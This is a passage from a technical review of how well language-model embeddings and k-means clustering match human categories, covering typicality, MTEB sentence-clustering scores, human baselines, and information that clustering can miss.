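| BERT-large, static | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| BERT-large, best layer for categories | −0.12 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3 70B, static | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3 70B, best layer for categories | −0.11 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

From these weak correlations, Shani and colleagues conclude that language models capture the boundaries of human categories but largely miss their internal structure.

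The choice of measure weakens this conclusion, because a category's name is not its most typical member. "Furniture" appears in sentences about shops and removals where "chair" would be unusual, so the distance between the two words partly reflects how people use the general word. The distance from the average of the category's members would be closer to Rosch's idea of a prototype. It is unclear which measure produced the numbers, since the main text describes the cosine between a word and the category's name, while the captions of the correlation tables describe a distance from the centre of a group.

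The correlations also seem to combine items from different categories. For the 48 items from 1973, the tables mark a correlation of 0.301 as significant and one of 0.280 as not significant, which fits a single correlation computed over all 48 items. With six items per category, a correlation within one category would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant.

Combining categories can hide a perfect rank correlation between typicality ratings and cosines. Suppose two categories have three items each, with typicality ratings of 3, 2 and 1. The items' cosines to the category name are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 in one category and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the other. The rank correlation is 1 within each category but only 0.48 over all six items, because the cosines are higher overall in one category.

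In a published follow-up, *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) avoided this problem by calculating the correlation separately for each category. They again found that cosine similarity matched typicality poorly. Their main results come from Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, and they too used the category's name. Combining categories therefore does not explain the poor match, but using the name still might.

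Bolik and colleagues also tested a more interpretable measure of similarity, the number of active sparse autoencoder features that two words share. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's vector as a small set of active features, many of which people can interpret. This overlap recovered category boundaries no better than cosine did, and its correlations with typicality were close to zero in most categories. However, they recorded only whether each feature was active, not how strongly, which may have removed the gradual differences that typicality depends on.

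The same kind of model looks better when its vectors are obtained another way. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave Llama 3 70B example definitions paired with words, followed by a new definition such as "Earth's natural satellite". They took the vector from which the model predicts the missing word, here "moon". With 24 examples, the model gave exactly the expected word 89% of the time.

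Similarities between these vectors correlated at 0.78 with people's ratings of word pairs, compared with 0.46 for FastText, a set of static embeddings. In another test, people picked the odd one out of three pictured objects. The vectors predicted their choice 52% of the time and FastText 43%, while guessing would be right 33% of the time.

These results do not directly contradict Shani and colleagues, because similarity between two objects is different from typicality. A definition also gives the model more information than a word alone, and similar things tend to have similar definitions. Still, Xu and colleagues show that weak results for Llama's embeddings of single words do not prove that the model lacks fine distinctions between concepts.

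Researchers can also test a model's predictions, without using cosines. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) used Italian categories for which people had listed examples. It compared how well a model predicted two sentences, one saying that the most readily named example is a type of the category and the other saying this of the least readily named example. Models favored the first sentence more reliably in categories for which people had listed few examples. How readily people name something is only an approximate guide to typicality, but these models evidently have some information about how examples rank within a category.

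### The claim that models compress more efficiently

Shani and colleagues make a broader claim, that language models favour statistical compression while people keep categories that are less efficient but richer in meaning. They base it on this score, in which lower values are better:

L = I(X; C) + β (1/N) Σ_j Σ_(x in group j) |x − m_j|²

Here N is the number of words, m_j is the centre of group j and β is a weight, which they set to 1. The first term, called complexity, is the information that a word's group gives about which word it is:

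I(X; C) = log₂ N − (1/N) Σ_j N_j log₂ N_j

N_j is the number of words in group j. The second term, called distortion, is the average squared distance between the words and the centres of their groups. The groups that k-means made from the models' embeddings had lower L than the human categories.

K-means nearly guarantees this result, because the distortion is the quantity J that k-means is designed to minimise, divided by N. The distortion measures how tightly the human categories fit the embeddings, but the people who made those categories had never seen the embeddings. Almost any categories from another source would look inefficient on this measure, including groups made from a different model.

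The four headline vectors used earlier to explain k-means illustrate the problem. Dividing them by topic gives a distortion of 1. If a person instead divides them by country, putting A with C and B with D, the distortion is 4. The complexity is 1 bit in both cases, so L is 2 for the topics and 5 for the countries. L is higher for the countries because the person's categories don't match the distances in this space, not because they are less efficient in general.

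Complexity can also favour k-means, which can lower it by returning one large group and several small ones. For a fixed number of groups, complexity is highest when they are all the same size, at 3.32 bits for ten groups. L also depends on the scale of the vectors. Doubling every number in them quadruples the distortion but leaves the complexity unchanged, so comparisons between models require a common scale.

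A fairer comparison would also measure the human categories in a space built from people's similarity judgements, and score the models' groups in that space. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) comes closer to this for emotions. People and eight language models rated the same emotional scenarios on 17 dimensions of the kind that might distinguish anger from fear. The models reproduced the broad arrangement of the emotions, but their ratings formed more compact and uniform categories than people's did. This supports part of Shani and colleagues' claim without relying on k-means to define efficiency. However, the study covers only emotions, and it tests the models' answers rather than their embeddings.

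### Different uses of one word

A static embedding combines all the senses of a word. This may be why RoBERTa has groups of "colours and flavours", since "orange" and "chocolate" can be either. Shani and colleagues argue that multiple senses cannot explain their results because most of their words have only one or two senses in WordNet. But the median is two, so many of the words are still ambiguous, and some have many more senses, such as "saw" and "block" with 28 each.

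Contextual embeddings allow a different test, which is to group many uses of one word and check whether the groups match its senses. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) provide related evidence from Pythia-14M, a very small language model. They sampled 780,000 tokens in context and divided them into groups with many links inside each group and few to the rest. Some of the 510 resulting groups separated different uses of the same token. Full stops in decimal numbers were in a different group from those that end statements, and asterisks used for multiplication were separate from those that mark emphasis.

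Gordon and colleagues computed each token's vector by making many small changes to the model's weights and measuring how the behaviour of each attention head, a component that passes information between tokens, varied with the model's error on that token. These vectors are not embeddings. Two tokens have similar vectors if the same components matter in similar ways for predicting them. The groups remained coherent in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. This is good evidence that these models process a full stop differently depending on its function, but it does not show that their embeddings would form the same groups, or that the senses of ordinary words separate as neatly.

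Groups of a word's uses can also reflect something other than sense. Li and colleagues explain that a word's contextual embeddings depend partly on its position, the punctuation and its grammatical role. They mention sentences about the song "Mary had a little lamb" as an example of an unhelpful use. Such sentences could form a tight group even though "lamb" has its usual meaning in them.

They filter out these uses by checking each one's nearest neighbours among the uses of all the words in the collection. If every neighbour is a use of the same word, the sentence probably expresses something peculiar to that word, so they leave it out of the average. Filtering raised the purity of their best vectors only from 76.9% to 77.4% on BM and from 57.2% to 57.9% on AP. Anyone testing for word senses would need people to label the sense in each sentence, and should check whether the groups match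 grammatical role or a stock phrase just as well.

### How categories form during training

Shani and colleagues compared the same human categories with word clusters from 57 versions of the language model OLMo-7B, saved throughout its training. The AMI rose from almost 0 to about 0.45 within the first 100,000 training steps, less than a fifth of the run, and then increased slowly. The layer that best matched the categories moved from about the 29th to the 23rd.

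Shani and colleagues interpret this move as a reorganisation that makes the model's representations more efficient. However, the position of the best layer is an unstable measure, because it can shift by several layers when neighbouring layers have similar scores. Other measures of the network's structure also changed quickly at first and slowly later, which suggests the two phases are real but does not show that efficiency explains them.

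*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) gives a mathematical account of why broad categories might form early. It starts from a table of which words can follow which contexts. The table below is a small invented example, where each context is a phrase such as "The organism that hunts is".

| Word | moves | hunts | uses sunlight | grows roots | is warm-blooded | lives in water |
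|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| trout | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| apple | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| tulip | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting each column's average and applying singular value decomposition gives the main directions along which the words differ. Each has a singular value, σ, that measures its importance. The direction that separates animals from plants has a σ of 2.12, because four contexts distinguish all the animals from all the plants and the other two add a little. The direction that separates dog from trout has a σ of 1. No direction separates apple from tulip, since they follow the same contexts.

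In a simplified model of training, Zhao and Thrampoulidis show that the time T needed to learn a direction is inversely proportional to its singular value:

T ∝ 1/σ

The model would therefore take about twice as long to separate dog from trout as to separate animals from plants. Their experiment with a small transformer fits this pattern. The transformer distinguished animals from plants after 20 passes through a similar but larger set of sentences. It learned finer categories, such as things that live in water, between passes 40 and 200.

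The simplified model assumes that embeddings have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words, but RoBERTa's have far fewer. The simplified model also uses squared error, which is not the usual training objective for language models. Large models may therefore learn in a less regular order.

The most important directions need not be semantic either. Zhao and Thrampoulidis applied k-means to data from children's stories and Wikipedia, limited to 1,000 words and 10,000 short contexts. Many of the resulting groups were grammatical, such as past-tense verbs and conjunctions. GPT-2, which was trained on far more text, had more groups based on meaning. Small collections of short contexts may contain too little information to separate words by meaning as well as by grammar.

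The emotion study examined later stages of training in one model family. The models already had compact emotion categories after midtraining, which comes between the initial training on general text and the final training that shapes a model's answers. The final training therefore did not create these categories.

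## What clusters of sentences have shown

Most published clustering results for sentences and longer texts come from the MTEB benchmark. It runs k-means on each clustering dataset with the correct number of groups. A model's clustering score is its average V-measure over all these datasets, out of 100.

### Scores on MTEB

The first version had eleven English clustering datasets, and Muennighoff and colleagues tested more than 30 models on them in 2022. The table compares some of the models' clustering scores with how well their cosine similarities agreed with people's ratings of sentence similarity.

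| Model | Training for sentences | Clustering | Agreement with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST5-XXL | Logically related sentence pairs | 43.7 | 82.6 |
| MPNet | Many kinds of text pair | 43.7 | 80.3 |
| BERT | None | 30.1 | 54.4 |
| LaBSE | Translations | 29.6 | 70.8 |
| SimCSE, unsupervised | Unlabelled sentences | 29.0 | 74.3 |
| LASER2 | Translations | 15.3 | 55.3 |

ST5-XXL had the highest score by a margin of 0.02, although it is nearly 50 times larger than MPNet.

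Agreement with people's similarity ratings was a poor guide to clustering performance. The unsupervised version of SimCSE starts from BERT and learns to match two slightly different vectors of the same sentence. This training raised agreement with the ratings by 20 points but lowered the clustering score by one point. LaBSE, which is trained to match sentences with their translations, shows a similar pattern. A model can learn to do this without learning where to place two different sentences on the same subject.

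Newer models score higher, but mostly on other versions of the benchmark. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) lists leading models with fewer than a billion parameters on the current English and multilingual versions. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) compares 36 models on a different set of tasks, MTEB(LLM).

| Version | Clustering scores |
|---|---|
| Original English, 2022 | ST5-XXL 43.7, MPNet 43.7 |
| Current English, models under a billion parameters | Tarka-Embedding-350M-V1 55.7, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B 54.1, jina-embed-v5-text-nano 53.5 |
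| Current multilingual, models under a billion parameters | jina-embed-v5-text-nano 52.7, nomic-embed-text-v2-moe 44.5 |
| MTEB(LLM) | SFR-2 66.7, Gemini Pro 66.6 |

The scores of 43.7, 55.7 and 66.7 come from different tests, so the rise does not measure progress. For the current English version, Enevoldsen and colleagues changed how the benchmark samples and scores the texts, and dropped tasks whose results they could predict from other tasks. *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?* (2026) lists the eight remaining clustering tasks. Five use scientific papers, two use Stack Exchange questions and one uses newsgroup posts. The Reddit datasets are no longer included.

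Enevoldsen and colleagues also left out datasets that developers often train on. But the two they name are search datasets, so the clustering tasks still overlap with many models' training data.

Scores within one version are easier to compare. Tarka scores 55.7 on the current English tasks, which is higher than the 51.4 of E5-mistral-7b-instruct, a model with 20 times as many parameters, but lower than the best scores in LG's comparison.

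*The Embedder's Dilemma* compared embedding models, such as SFR-2, with general language models, such as Gemini Pro, on MTEB(LLM). It found no statistically reliable difference in clustering performance between the two types. Individual models still varied greatly, and Gemini Flash-Lite scored only 21.7.

The best model can depend on the score, even on one collection of texts. *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings* (2026) tested 22 models on patents. Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B had the highest V-measure, 0.534, but the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B had the highest ARI, 0.348 compared with 0.339. The ARI does not use the distances between clusters, so a high ARI does not show that the clusters are well separated, although the paper interprets it that way. A more likely explanation is that the ARI is more sensitive to large categories, and a difference of 0.009 could also be due to chance.

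### How people do on the same tasks

A score of 55.7 is hard to interpret without knowing how well people would do. In *HUME*, El Assadi, Chung and colleagues (2025) had people do embedding tasks from MTEB by hand. For each English clustering task, two annotators independently sorted 30 texts into groups without seeing the labels. The researchers then ran 13 embedding models on the same texts.

| Task | Agreement between annotators (ARI) | The annotators' V-measures | Average | Best model |
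|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiCities: articles about cities | 0.91 | 95.2 and 100 | 97.6 | 100 |
| Reddit posts | 0.42 | 63.2 and 74.4 | 68.8 | 100 |
| SIB-200: sentences by topic | 0.15 | 41.8 and 66.3 | 54.0 | 83.3 |
| arXiv papers | −0.001 | 35.3 and 63.2 | 49.2 | 84.6 |

People averaged 67.4 over the four tasks and scored higher than seven of the 13 models. The best single model, SFR-Embedding-Mistral, averaged 85.1. People beat 11 models on WikiCities, where the annotators agreed almost completely, but only three on arXiv papers, where agreement was no better than chance.

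El Assadi and colleagues attribute the arXiv result to the labels. One of the arXiv papers uses wavelet analysis, a mathematical technique, to study how dengue cases in Costa Rica vary with weather and vegetation. It could reasonably go with epidemiology, signal processing or environmental science. If one annotator sorts such papers by method and another sorts them by application, both groupings may be sensible and still have an ARI near zero.

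The arXiv label records only one of these choices. A model that scores 84.6 matches arXiv's categories better than the annotators did, but this is weak evidence that its embeddings represent the papers' meaning better. The model may have learned the categories in training, whereas the annotators had to invent their own. The score still shows that the embeddings are organised much as arXiv is, which k-means could not have achieved by chance.

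Ambiguity may not be the only reason for the annotators' low agreement. They were experienced in language technology but had no special training in the papers' subjects, and El Assadi and colleagues accept that experts would probably do better. Repeating the test with specialists would help show how much of the disagreement came from ambiguous categories rather than a lack of knowledge.

A task on which people agree may not be a demanding test of meaning either. The WikiCities labels are countries, and an article about a city nearly always names its country, so people and models can probably group these articles well by matching names. El Assadi and colleagues recommend that developers concentrate on tasks where people agree, but developers would also need to compare their results with those from plain word counts to tell whether such a task requires more than shared vocabulary.

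The samples are also very small, which affects the V-measure in particular. If 30 texts fall into five equal categories, random groups of the same sizes have an average V-measure of 22. With ten categories, the average is 56, which is higher than the annotators' 49.2 on arXiv. So how much better than chance the annotators did depends on the number of categories.

Small samples probably also help explain why models score higher in *HUME* than on the full benchmark. MPNet averaged 59.7 on *HUME*'s English tasks and 43.7 on the original MTEB. The annotators had a further disadvantage because, unlike k-means, they did not have the correct number of groups.

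*HUME* treats the range between the two annotators' scores as a 95% confidence interval, and counts a model outside it as significantly different from people. This is too lenient, because there is only a 50% chance that the median person's score lies between the scores of two randomly chosen people. The results for SIB-200 also suggest large differences between individuals. A single annotator scored 76.0 on it in Arabic, 22 points above the English average, and the language alone is unlikely to explain this.

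El Assadi and colleagues want MTEB to replace its arXiv clustering task and to publish human agreement next to model scores. Two of the eight clustering tasks in the current English version are still arXiv tasks.

### Sentences that express the same relation

A sentence embedding could reflect a sentence's topic without reflecting what the sentence asserts. The *New York Times* sentences described earlier provide a finer test, because their labels name relations between entities. An and colleagues embedded these sentences with nine methods, all from 2021 or earlier, and used k-means to divide each set of vectors into 24 groups, to match the number of relations.

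An and colleagues found that full sentences clustered poorly by relation with every method, and that shorter extracts did better. Four methods did best on the words from one entity to the other. Four others did best on an even shorter extract, the two entities and one word on either side of each. They measured this with homogeneity and found the same pattern with seven other scores.

The improvement may come mostly from the kinds of entity named in the extracts rather than the relations between them. In the sentence about Bobby Fischer, the extract from one entity to the other is just "Reykjavik, Iceland", which has no word for the relation. Even if the embedding captured only that the extract names two places, clustering would group it with others labelled "contains". Extracts about birthplaces would fall in a different cluster because they name a person and a place. A stricter test would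 compare relations that link the same kinds of entity, such as place of birth and place of death.

An and colleagues also examined the embedding space without k-means. Using embeddings from one of the better methods, they linked every two texts that were closer together than the average pair with the same relation. About 60% of the texts ended up in one large connected network. The relation "contains" accounted for 50% of that network with full sentences and 55% with the extracts. Its share of all the sentences was 48%, so it was only slightly overrepresented in the network.

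Length also seems to influence these distances. When An and colleagues picked two of the most connected items among the full sentences, both were fragments, one of them "Of Plandome, New York."

These results say little about current models, which have far more training.

### Thirteen ways to change a sentence

The Czech COSTRA sentences allow a more controlled test. Zhang and colleagues compared the embeddings of original sentences and their variations to see whether each kind of change produced similar differences. They used LaBSE and a small multilingual version of SBERT, a model trained for sentence similarity.

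| Result over several tests | Kinds of change |
|---|---|
| Good with both models | ban, possibility, past, future |
| Mixed | generalisation, simple style, nonstandard style, opposite meaning, different meaning |
| Weak in nearly every test | paraphrase, minimal change, formal style, nonsense |

In one test, researchers averaged the difference vectors for one kind of change over 80% of the sentences, then added that average to the embeddings of other original sentences. For example, adding the average "past" difference to a sentence's embedding should give roughly the embedding of its past version. With SBERT, the cosine similarity between the predicted and real embeddings was 0.93 for "past".

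This result is less impressive than it sounds because variations on the same original sentence are similar anyway. When the researchers shuffled the kinds of change, the cosine was still 0.72 to 0.78. Predictions for generalisation were worse than this baseline, at 0.70 for SBERT and 0.66 for LaBSE. A sentence can be generalised to many different degrees, so an average difference may fit none of them well.

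A stricter version of the test compares each prediction with all the variations of the new original. On average, the predictions were closest to the right kind of change for 12 of the 13 kinds with LaBSE and for 9 with SBERT. The differences therefore contain some information about most kinds of change.

Whether this information would produce separate clusters is another matter. Zhang and colleagues measured separation with the Calinski–Harabasz index:

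CH = [B / (K − 1)] / [W / (N − K)]

K is the number of kinds of change and N is the number of difference vectors. B measures how far the averages of the kinds lie from the overall average, with each kind weighted by its size. W is the sum of the squared distances from each vector to the average of its own kind. A higher index means the kinds are better separated.

The index was 28.4 for SBERT and 44.9 for LaBSE, compared with less than 0.6 for shuffled labels. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the index grows with the number of sentences. With 13 kinds of change and 6,842 variations, these values mean that the kind of change accounts for only about 5% of the squared spread of the vectors for SBERT and 7% for LaBSE. K-means would probably miss most of the 13 kinds, because nearly all the spread lies within them.

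Word counts identified the four most successful kinds about as well as embeddings did, so those successes may reflect vocabulary alone. The weak results may arise partly because some kinds overlap. A change to a simple or formal style is usually also a paraphrase, and people might struggle to tell them apart too. A weak result for paraphrases could even mean that the model did well. If it gave a sentence and its paraphrase the same embedding, the difference between the embeddings would be zero and there would be nothing to cluster.

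Classifiers trained on the differences failed more clearly on COSTRA's nonsense sentences, which were made by shuffling words, as in "Life lost members of my family". A reader would spot these immediately, but the classifiers' F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was below 0.4 out of 1. They also did poorly on opposite meanings, with scores below 0.5.

### Clusters without labels

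Researchers increasingly cluster unlabeled texts to find out what a large collection contains. They embed and group the texts, look for words that are unusually common in each group, and name the group themselves or have a language model do it. *When Agents Talk* (2026) applied this method to 228,684 posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and condensed 15 keywords per group into a short topic name. Without labels, researchers cannot calculate a V-measure, so the conclusions depend on whether the groups are meaningful and the names are accurate.

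In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three copies of a language model talk for 1,000 rounds without a task or topic, and repeated this three times for each of five models. The vocabulary kept growing, but the embeddings stayed fairly close to where they began, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.81 between the last 500 rounds and the first ten.

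To see what the embeddings distinguished, Kong and colleagues made one vector for every ten rounds, which gave 300 per model. They grouped these with a version of k-means based on cosine, and chose the number of groups by silhouette, group size and stability. They looked for distinguishing words and wrote descriptions only after fixing the groups. The table shows the two groups for Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft.

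| Some of the most distinctive words | Description |
|---|---|
| information, response, clarity, context, clarify | Task clarification, context, and structured response |
| feedback, engagement, implement, learning, improvement | Feedback, learning, and implementation |

Naming the groups last prevents the researchers from adjusting the groups to fit an expected story, but the names can still be wrong. Even if a collection is divided at random, each group has ten most distinctive words, and a language model can usually find a plausible heading for them.

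The two Phi-4 groups appeared in all three conversations, which suggests that they reflect recurring content. For other models, the groups sometimes reflected which conversation the text came from. The AMI between groups and conversations ranged from 0.20 to 1.00 across the five models, where 1.00 means that each conversation formed its own group. The AMI between groups and the stage of the conversation was at most 0.14. Each conversation had its own randomly assigned agent names, which may have helped to separate the conversations. Replacing the names before embedding the text would test this.

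The groups were not far apart either, with an average cosine distance (one minus the cosine) of 0.16 between their centres. The descriptions in the table may make the Phi-4 groups sound more distinct than they are, because the method lists only words that differ between groups.

Kong and colleagues also checked whether the distances reflected meaning. They selected 200 pairs of ten-round extracts, evenly spread from the closest to the most distant. Two language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, rated how similar the two extracts in each pair were in meaning, without seeing the embeddings. Both models tended to rate more distant pairs as less similar, with rank correlations of −0.86 and −0.72.

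This is good evidence that the distances reflect differences in meaning across the whole collection, though the evaluators judged pairs of extracts rather than groups or their names. The sampling also made the test easier, because about 80% of all possible pairs come from two different models. The groups divide the text of a single model, where differences are often smaller. A check on pairs from the same model would be more relevant to the groups.

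### Checking the names

One way to check the names is to give a judge a text and the full list of names, and count how often the judge picks the name of the text's group. With 20 groups, guessing would be right 5% of the time. The judge can be a person or a language model, but should not be the one who wrote the names. It helps to run the same test on random groups for comparison, since their names should fail it however plausible they sound.

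A cluster's name can be wrong for many of its texts if it is based on only a few of them. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) had a language model name each topic from its keywords and one example document, which may not represent the rest. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of what people ask AI coding assistants, based each description on the 100 most typical prompts in a group. Half of its groups had more than about 1,100 prompts, so a description could fit those 100 and be wrong for many of the others. A check of the descriptions should use texts drawn at random from the whole group. *SWE-chat*'s 20 groups also covered only 47.6% of the prompts, so their descriptions don't apply to the rest.

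Reviewers can also look for groups that share something other than a topic. In *Let There Be Claws* (2026), an analysis of early posts on Moltbook, the largest group consisted entirely of posts in Chinese. Its keywords included the Chinese for "hello everyone", and the posts discussed AI agents and identity. Language probably held the group together, but a topic name alone would hide this. The analysis also had the opposite problem, splitting the 413 appearances of one AI persona's post title over four groups. Comparing the groups with the language, author and date of each text would reveal both problems.

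*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) added a review step to its analysis of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A language model either renamed groups with unclear names or flagged them as mixed. The researchers then moved conversations from the mixed groups to the closest clearly defined topic. This produced 36 to 53 topics per country, covering 91% to 95% of conversations. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) describes a similar procedure in which people also reviewed all the final names.

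This kind of review catches obvious mistakes, but a reviewer who has already seen a name may accept it because it sounds reasonable. Moving conversations changes the groups after they have been named, so any measure of how well the names fit should use the final groups.

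## Information that clustering misses

A low clustering score can mean that embeddings lack a piece of information, or that other differences between the texts have more influence on the distances. The second explanation probably applies to the Czech sentences, because their vectors contained some information about most kinds of change but barely clustered by it.

Grouping can lose information about a label but cannot add any, a rule known as the data-processing inequality. With X for the embedding, L for the label and G for the group, the information in the embedding divides into two parts:

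I(X; L) = I(G; L) + I(X; L | G)

The information an embedding contains about a label is the sum of what its group reveals about the label and what the grouping loses. A clustering test measures only the first part. With two groups, that part is at most 1 bit, however much information the embeddings contain. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) applies the same decomposition to any function of an embedding.

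### An example with topic and stance

Suppose a model gives four texts the vectors below. The first number depends on the topic and the second on the stance (whether the writer is for or against the proposal).

| Text | Topic | Stance | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city should close its centre to cars | transport | for | (3, 1) |
| Closing the centre to cars would ruin the shops | transport | against | (3, −1) |
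| The country should build nuclear power stations | energy | for | (−3, 1) |
| Nuclear power stations cost too much to build | energy | against | (−3, −1) |

The next table gives J, the total squared distance that k-means is meant to minimise, for each kind of split into two groups. It shows J first for these vectors, then for the same vectors with the second number stretched to ±4.

| Division | J with stance at ±1 | J with stance at ±4 |
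|---|---|---|
| By topic | 4 | 64 |
| By stance | 36 | 36 |
| One text against the other three | 26.7 | 66.7 |
| First and fourth texts against the other two | 40 | 100 |

The best division of the original vectors matches topic perfectly and has a V-measure of 0 against stance. After the stretch, these two results are reversed.

A linear probe can identify the stance without error in both cases, because the second number is positive for every text in favour and negative for every text against. Multiplying this number by four does not change its sign, and no information is lost because dividing it by four restores the original vectors. In both cases the embeddings contain 1 bit about topic and 1 bit about stance, but clustering them into two groups can recover only one of these bits.

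With four groups, each text gets its own group. If there were many texts at each of the four points, every group would contain a single topic and a single stance, and the V-measure would be 0.67 against either set of labels. Repeating the clustering with more groups can therefore reveal a property that a larger difference had hidden.

The score for stance would also rise if stance happened to correlate with topic, even if the second number did not affect the clustering. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) raises this problem for websites where people vote on one another's statements. People approved more of the statements whose embeddings were close to that of their own statement, but the embeddings may have been close because the statements shared a topic, wording or style that happened to correlate with agreement.

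### Larger differences in real embeddings

Language can dominate distances, as topic does in the example. Fan and colleagues embedded summaries of Swiss court decisions with a multilingual model, E5, and found that the direction of greatest spread separated German from French almost perfectly. They then searched for each summary's counterpart in the other language. With the largest E5 model, the closest vector was the right one 30% of the time. This rose to 85% after they removed the information that a linear classifier could use to tell the languages apart. The embeddings already contained the information needed to match the cases, but language had more influence on which vectors were close.

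In Zhang and colleagues' plots of the Czech sentences, groups for past and future likewise appeared only after they had subtracted the embedding of each original sentence. This is weaker evidence about what a single embedding contains, because the subtraction uses a second one.

Stance seems to have little influence on the distances in ordinary embedding models. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026) studied searches for arguments that support or attack a claim. Before the models were trained for stance, deleting the stance verb from the search instruction hardly changed the similarities. The training made them better at finding attacking arguments but less precise in representing the claim's topic. Any training for stance will probably have this drawback, since one set of distances cannot give priority to both stance and topic.

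Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, measured how much a test based on distances can miss. They had three chat models play 30 invented characters in 15-turn conversations, and took the vector of the last token before each reply. They then tried to identify the character from each vector, once with a linear probe and once from the labels of the ten nearest vectors by cosine similarity. The scores below are AUCs, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

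| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.972 | 0.733 | 0.804 |
| Nearest vectors | 0.771 | 0.556 | 0.574 |
| Nearest vectors, in ten directions chosen with the labels | 0.909 | 0.661 | 0.709 |
| Nearest vectors, in the ten directions of greatest spread | 0.749 | 0.519 | 0.537 |

Both methods use labels, so labels alone cannot explain why the probe did better. The last row shows a risk of reducing embeddings to a few dimensions before clustering. Keeping the directions of greatest spread made the results worse, just as keeping only the first number in the example would delete stance.

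A distance-based test misses more information about some properties than others. For the sentiment of single sentences, the probe scored only 0.03 to 0.09 higher. The characters may also be easy for a probe to identify. If every conversation with a character starts from the same description, the probe could learn to detect that description rather than the character's manner of speaking.

### Grouping by instruction

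An instruction-aware embedding of a text depends on a stated purpose, such as grouping news by topic or by place. Developers usually produce these embeddings by training a model on texts paired with instructions. *Don't Reinvent the Wheel* (2025) instead adapts ordinary embeddings, arguing that they already contain the relevant information but don't prioritize it. It derives labels from the instruction and uses them to learn a transformation of the whole embedding space, much like the stretch in the example.

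Luo and Chatziafratis (2026), in *Lend Me Your Eyes*, introduce a method called Attention Relay that requires no training. It uses a chat model to decide which words of a text should count most:

1. Give the chat model the text, followed by a question such as "Where did the news happen?" and a request for a one-word answer.
2. At the point where the model is about to answer, record how much attention one of its layers gives to each token of the text, and scale these weights to add up to 1.
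3. Transfer the weights to the embedding model's tokens by matching characters, because the two models may split words differently.
4. Multiply the embedding model's own pooling weights by the transferred ones, and rescale the result to add up to 1.

If r_i is the embedding model's usual weight for token i and w_i is the transferred weight, the new weight is:

r′_i = r_i w_i / Σ_j r_j w_j

The embedding model doesn't take the question as input, so it can't weight words by their relevance to it. Suppose the model represents the words of "banks merge in Tokyo" as (4, 0), (4, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 4), where the first number represents business and the second represents Japan. The plain average is (2, 1), which mostly reflects business. If the words were weighted for a question about place, with 0.7 for "Tokyo" and 0.1 for each other word, the embedding would be (0.8, 2.8), which mostly reflects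 Japan.

Luo and Chatziafratis applied Attention Relay to five embedding models and 2,144 *New York Times* articles labelled by topic and country. A linear probe identified the country from the ordinary embeddings with 94% to 96% accuracy. Attention Relay changed the probe's accuracy by less than a point, but raised the V-measure for country by 15 to 27 points. The ordinary embeddings therefore contained information about the country that clustering missed.

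The result was different for FewNerd, a collection of single sentences of about 30 words, each labeled with the type of one marked name. The sentences often contain names of other types too. Attention Relay raised the probe's accuracy by 3 to 11 points and the V-measure by 2 to 7 points. Pooling averages over all the words, which gives a single name little weight, so even a probe trained with labels had trouble recovering the name's type. A low clustering score on these sentences is therefore partly due to pooling.

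Attention Relay goes back to the individual token vectors and averages them differently, so the new embedding can contain information that the old one had lost. The higher probe accuracy therefore does not violate the data-processing inequality.

The gains depended on specific words. When Luo and Chatziafratis shuffled the weights within each text, at most about a third of the gain remained. For four of the five models, the gain for location was two to six times larger in articles that named the country or its people than in articles that only implied the place. New weights can only select from what the embedding model computes, so they cannot supply a city's country if the model does not represent it. The probe's high accuracy may also depend mainly on country names, and a probe trained on word counts would show how much the embeddings add.

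Training with instructions still works better in some cases. In a test on customer messages, an embedding had to place each message closer to one with the same emotion or one with the same need, depending on the question. Ignoring the question would give 50% accuracy. Attention Relay from a small chat model was correct 63% to 79% of the time, compared with 95% for an embedding model trained with instructions.

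### Different vectors for the same sentence

*Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (Nastase and Merlo, 2025) examines whether two vectors for the same sentence have to be close to contain the same information. It represents each sentence by the average of its token vectors, by the vector of the special token at its start, and by the vector of one random token, and trains linear probes on 216 language tasks. The table shows the average scores on the tasks about word forms, such as whether a noun and its verb agree.

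| Model | Cosine between average and special token | Average | Special token | Random token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | low | 0.706 | 0.698 | 0.559 |
| Multilingual RoBERTa | high | 0.667 | 0.339 | 0.521 |
| DeBERTa | near 0 | 0.871 | 0.740 | 0.652 |
| Electra | near 0 | 0.904 | 0.878 | 0.696 |

The clearest case is Electra, where the average and the special token point in almost unrelated directions but perform about equally well, while the random token is close in direction to the average but performs much worse. DeBERTa supports the claim less well than Nastase and Merlo suggest, because the average performs clearly better than the special token.

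For Electra, a network trained to detect a sentence's pattern of phrases from one kind of vector worked about as well on kinds it wasn't trained on. The different kinds of vector therefore seem to encode the pattern in the same way, even though they are nearly at right angles to each other.

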